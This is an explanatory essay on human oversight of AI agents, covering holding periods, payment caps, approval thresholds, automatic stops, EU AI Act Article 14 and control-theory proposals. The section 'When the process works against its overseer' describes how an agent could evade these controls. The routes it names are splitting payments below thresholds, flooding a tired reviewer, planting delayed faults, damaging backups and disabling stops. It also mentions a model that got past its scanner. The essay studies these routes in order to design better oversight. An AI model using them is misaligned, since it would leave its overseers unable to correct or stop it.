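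A holding period goes further than a cap because, if it lasts longer than the overseer's latency, she can stop a held action before it has any effect. Every held action is delayed, but other work need not wait. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends software that traces which of an agent's planned steps depend on the held one and carries on with the rest. Suppose a job takes ten hours, two of which depend on an approval that takes four hours to arrive. If the agent asks for approval at the start and waits, the job takes 14 hours. If it asks at the start and then does the other eight hours of work, the job still takes ten.

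If actions are reversible, the overseer can correct mistakes afterwards, so a late response does less harm. The organisation pays for backups, and when it restores the last good copy it loses any work done since. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has done something irreversible.

If only high-stakes actions need approval, the overseer has fewer decisions to make and other actions don't have to wait. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action. It recommends choosing where a human decides based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and requiring fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable.

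There is some evidence that asking for fewer approvals can improve safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who tires as requests increase, and found that safety first rises and then falls as more actions go to her. In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. If a program sends the reviewer the 50 that look riskiest, including eight of the dangerous ones, and she catches 90% of those eight, she stops about seven. If it sends her all 1,000 and fatigue cuts her catch rate to 30%, she stops three.

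Turan's reviewer is simulated, so the best number of requests for a real one is still unknown, though Anthropic's testers got worse as they saw more prompts, which supports the general pattern. It is also hard to decide which actions deserve approval. When people labelled Turan's 125 test actions, chosen to include many hard cases, their agreement on which were risky was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

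A safe default determines what happens when the overseer doesn't answer. In the payment example, held payments go out after 24 hours unless she objects. If they stayed on hold until she approved them, the company would be safe even if she were ill, but suppliers would have to wait until she recovered. But stopping isn't always safe. An agent halfway through moving a database may do more damage by stopping than by finishing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares an escalator, which anyone can stop with a button, with a chemical plant, which operators have to shut down in sequence, and a railway, where stopping one train affects others.

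Automatic stops act without waiting for the overseer, so they can limit harm that happens too fast for any person to react. Stock exchanges have long used them. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close normally halts trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% rule took effect four times in March 2020. Prices steadied after the five-second pause in the Flash Crash, but nobody can test what would have happened in either case without a pause.

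China's experience with trading halts was worse. In January 2016, its stock exchanges introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Many critics thought the rule had made the falls worse, because investors hurried to sell before the next halt could stop them. An AI agent that knew it was near a limit might also change its behaviour, so designers should test for this.

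Perez used two language models to classify reports of harm from AI incidents. The models found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents Perez kept. When an agentic system could have been stopped, what was missing was usually the technical means to do it. These results show that stops are rare, but not that they work.

A stop that depends on people can also fail when the button is in plain view. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. People walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man later died.

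### When the process works against its overseer

All these tools work well against honest mistakes. Against an agent that tries to get round them, each needs a further condition:

| Tool | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| Cap | The agent can't raise the cap or act through other accounts |
| Holding period | Someone looks during the hold and can recognise the harm |
| Reversible actions | The agent can't damage the backups |
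| Approval for high stakes | Something other than the agent decides what counts as high stakes |
| Safe default | The agent can't forge an answer or exploit the default |
| Automatic stop | The agent can't disable the stop or keep running elsewhere |

A cap that the bank enforces is fairly robust because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. But if a company runs thirty agents and they act together, a cap of $42,000 an hour on each agent still allows $1.26 million an hour, so the company also needs a cap on the total.

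Approval rules are easier to evade. An agent can split one large payment into many below the threshold, much as OpenAI's long-running model got past its scanner. It could also hide a malicious request among so many harmless ones that a tired reviewer approves it. Turan calls this a flooding attack and finds that a program that accounts for the reviewer's workload can help resist it.

The weakest arrangement relies on the agent to ask for help when it is uncertain. This is useful when an honest agent has an ambiguous instruction, but a dishonest agent can choose not to ask. An agent might also evade a holding period. If it inserts a fault that has no effect for a month into a program, a reviewer who examines the change for 24 hours might see nothing wrong.

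### Slow the process or speed up the overseer?

When losses grow steadily, halving their growth rate reduces them as much as halving the overseer's latency, so the choice depends on cost. In the payment example, the manager would have to respond 2,160 times as fast to keep the loss within bounds. The alternative was to hold 2% of payments for a day and limit the rest to their usual rate. Slowing a few dangerous actions often costs much less than speeding up a person, and higher pay can't reduce the manager's response time below some minimum.

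Speeding up the overseer makes the most sense when delay itself does harm. If a security agent waits an hour for approval to block an intruder, the intruder can do damage during that hour. *Regulating AI Agents* also notes that oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, their ability to work on their own. Better displays and more reviewers can help reduce the delay.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a compromise in which a company monitors each reviewer's workload and, when it gets too high, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers. The process then runs only as fast as people can check the part that needs checking. This would also show managers how much output they lose by having too few reviewers, a loss many companies now avoid by letting the quality of review fall.

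Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the broader problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them. The gap widens whenever AI capability grows faster than that capacity. They add that neither quantity has an agreed unit, and that a widening gap doesn't prove control inadequate. The payment example supports this second point. If the company replaced its agent with a far more capable one, the company's maximum loss would stay the same, provided the new agent couldn't get round the bank's limits.

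Competition pushes companies to remove delays. *AI Agents Under EU Law* warns that organisations have an incentive to reduce oversight if it becomes a bottleneck. The pressure depends on whether customers notice the delay. A company is unlikely to lose customers because it pays new suppliers a day late, but a trading firm that held every order for a minute would soon lose them.

A rule that applies to everyone removes that disadvantage. When an exchange halts trading, no trader gains by carrying on. The exchange's pause in the Flash Crash worked this way, unlike the pauses firms chose for themselves. AI companies face a similar problem. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Perez replies that agreeing on a pace wouldn't settle who may stop a system that is already running, or on what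 evidence. Only seven of the forty governance instruments Perez surveyed contain binding requirements about stopping.

### Could a slow reviewer satisfy Article 14?

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state".

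These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new dates. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, they apply from 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, these uses include AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* confirms that both dates apply to the oversight article. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

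Article 14 requires measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but sets no response time. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an overseer in this sense doesn't have to take part in every decision, as long as she has a real capacity to intervene. A person who approves everything without thought could take part in every decision and still provide no oversight.

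So a slow reviewer could probably comply where her response still comes in time to help. If a bank's system wrongly refuses a loan and she reverses the refusal three days later, the applicant can usually still borrow the money. But the right to reverse a decision would help little if a system controlling part of a power grid made a mistake that caused a blackout within seconds. The provider of that system would have to build in both automatic limits and a way for people to stop it.

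Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend a form of oversight that suits slow reviewers. The overseer sets rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, and afterwards inspects what it did and revises the rules. In their example, a research leader's agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She would lose the benefit of the agent if she approved each reply, but she can tell it beforehand which work is confidential and which messages to bring to her. Baum and colleagues argue that this could satisfy Article 14 but recognise that it could also give her an illusion of control.

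Mitchell and colleagues argue that rules and later inspection aren't enough, because nobody can list everything a flexible agent might do and people who review only its output miss some errors. They conclude that oversight has to take place while the agent works. They make a convincing case for real-time checks, but some of those checks can be automatic, like a bank's hourly cap.

The Act requires a delay in one case. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification by certain remote biometric systems, such as face recognition in public places, before anyone acts on it. If each check takes two minutes, a pair of reviewers can clear at most 240 identifications in an eight-hour day, and the rest must wait. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

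The Act does less to ensure that oversight happens in practice. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that providers must design oversight measures, but that the organisations using the systems have no clear duty to carry them out beyond assigning competent staff and monitoring the system. It also criticises Article 14 for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing it is technically feasible. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find that the rule on over-reliance requires providers to enable awareness of the problem but leaves responsibility for preventing it unevenly divided. Awareness may not help much, since a reviewer who knows she tends to approve too readily can still do so after fifty prompts.

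In a chapter summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), Melanie Fink judges whether oversight is effective by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds self-control and fitting intentions. A reviewer with every personal quality on these lists would still fail if her employer gave her ten seconds per case. Fink warns that such a reviewer could become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures she had no realistic chance of preventing.

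### Could control theory prove that a design works?

Engineers can often prove that a controller will keep a motor or an aircraft within safe limits. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that AI alignment research should aim for similar proofs. Many current methods show only that a particular model behaved well in particular tests, and researchers seldom study how one safeguard affects another.

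Perrier proposes an *Alignment Control Stack* of ten layers. The lowest three are hardware, system software and the programming framework. The middle four are the model's architecture, training, behaviour and internal workings. The top three cover safety and human preferences, interactions between agents, and society. For each layer, engineers would specify what they can measure and what they can change, and prove a guarantee that the layer above could rely on, much as a level controller relies on a flow controller.

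Some lower layers already offer such guarantees. An operating system can limit how much memory a program uses, whatever the program does. The bank's cap on payments is similar, since the company can work out the most the agent could spend without knowing how the agent reasons.

For the harder layers, Perrier offers a simple mathematical model. A language model has a list of internal numbers, its *weights*, which training changes in small steps:

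next weights = weights − correction + noise

A safety score depends on the weights:

score = c · weights + measurement noise

Here c lists the known effect of each weight on the score. In the standard solution from control theory, a *Kalman filter* estimates the weights from the scores, and a second rule uses the estimate to choose the correction. If the system is linear, the noise is normally distributed, and the penalty grows with the square of the error, engineers can design the two parts separately and the combination is still the best possible.

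Perrier's model assumes away the main difficulty, which is that developers don't know how a real model's weights produce its behaviour. It treats the weights as hidden and their link to behaviour as known, whereas developers can read a real model's weights exactly.

It also shows how little an overseer can learn from a single score. Suppose there are only two weights and the score depends on the first. The filter can track the first weight but gets no information about the second. If noise typically moves the second weight by 1 at each step, the filter's estimate of that weight will be off by about 100 after 10,000 steps. The safety score could stay on target while some other part of the model's behaviour changed completely, and reading the same score faster wouldn't help.

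Perrier responds to the objection that language models are too large and unpredictable for such methods by pointing out that control theory has tools for uncertain systems. But those tools usually need a limit on the uncertainty or a description of its probabilities, and nobody has a reliable one for how a language model will act in a new situation. To the objection that a system may satisfy a formal goal in a way its designers didn't intend, Perrier answers that every method based on optimisation has this problem, and that control theory can allow for attempts to exploit the goal. The first point is true but doesn't solve the problem, and the second requires designers to describe the possible exploits in advance.

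The proposal is a position paper, and researchers would still have to do the central work of building a model of AI agents that is accurate and simple enough to analyse, designing controls with provable guarantees, and making them work on large systems. Until they do, most guarantees available for AI agents will concern the limits around an agent, such as the hourly cap on payments, and not what the agent chooses to do within them.
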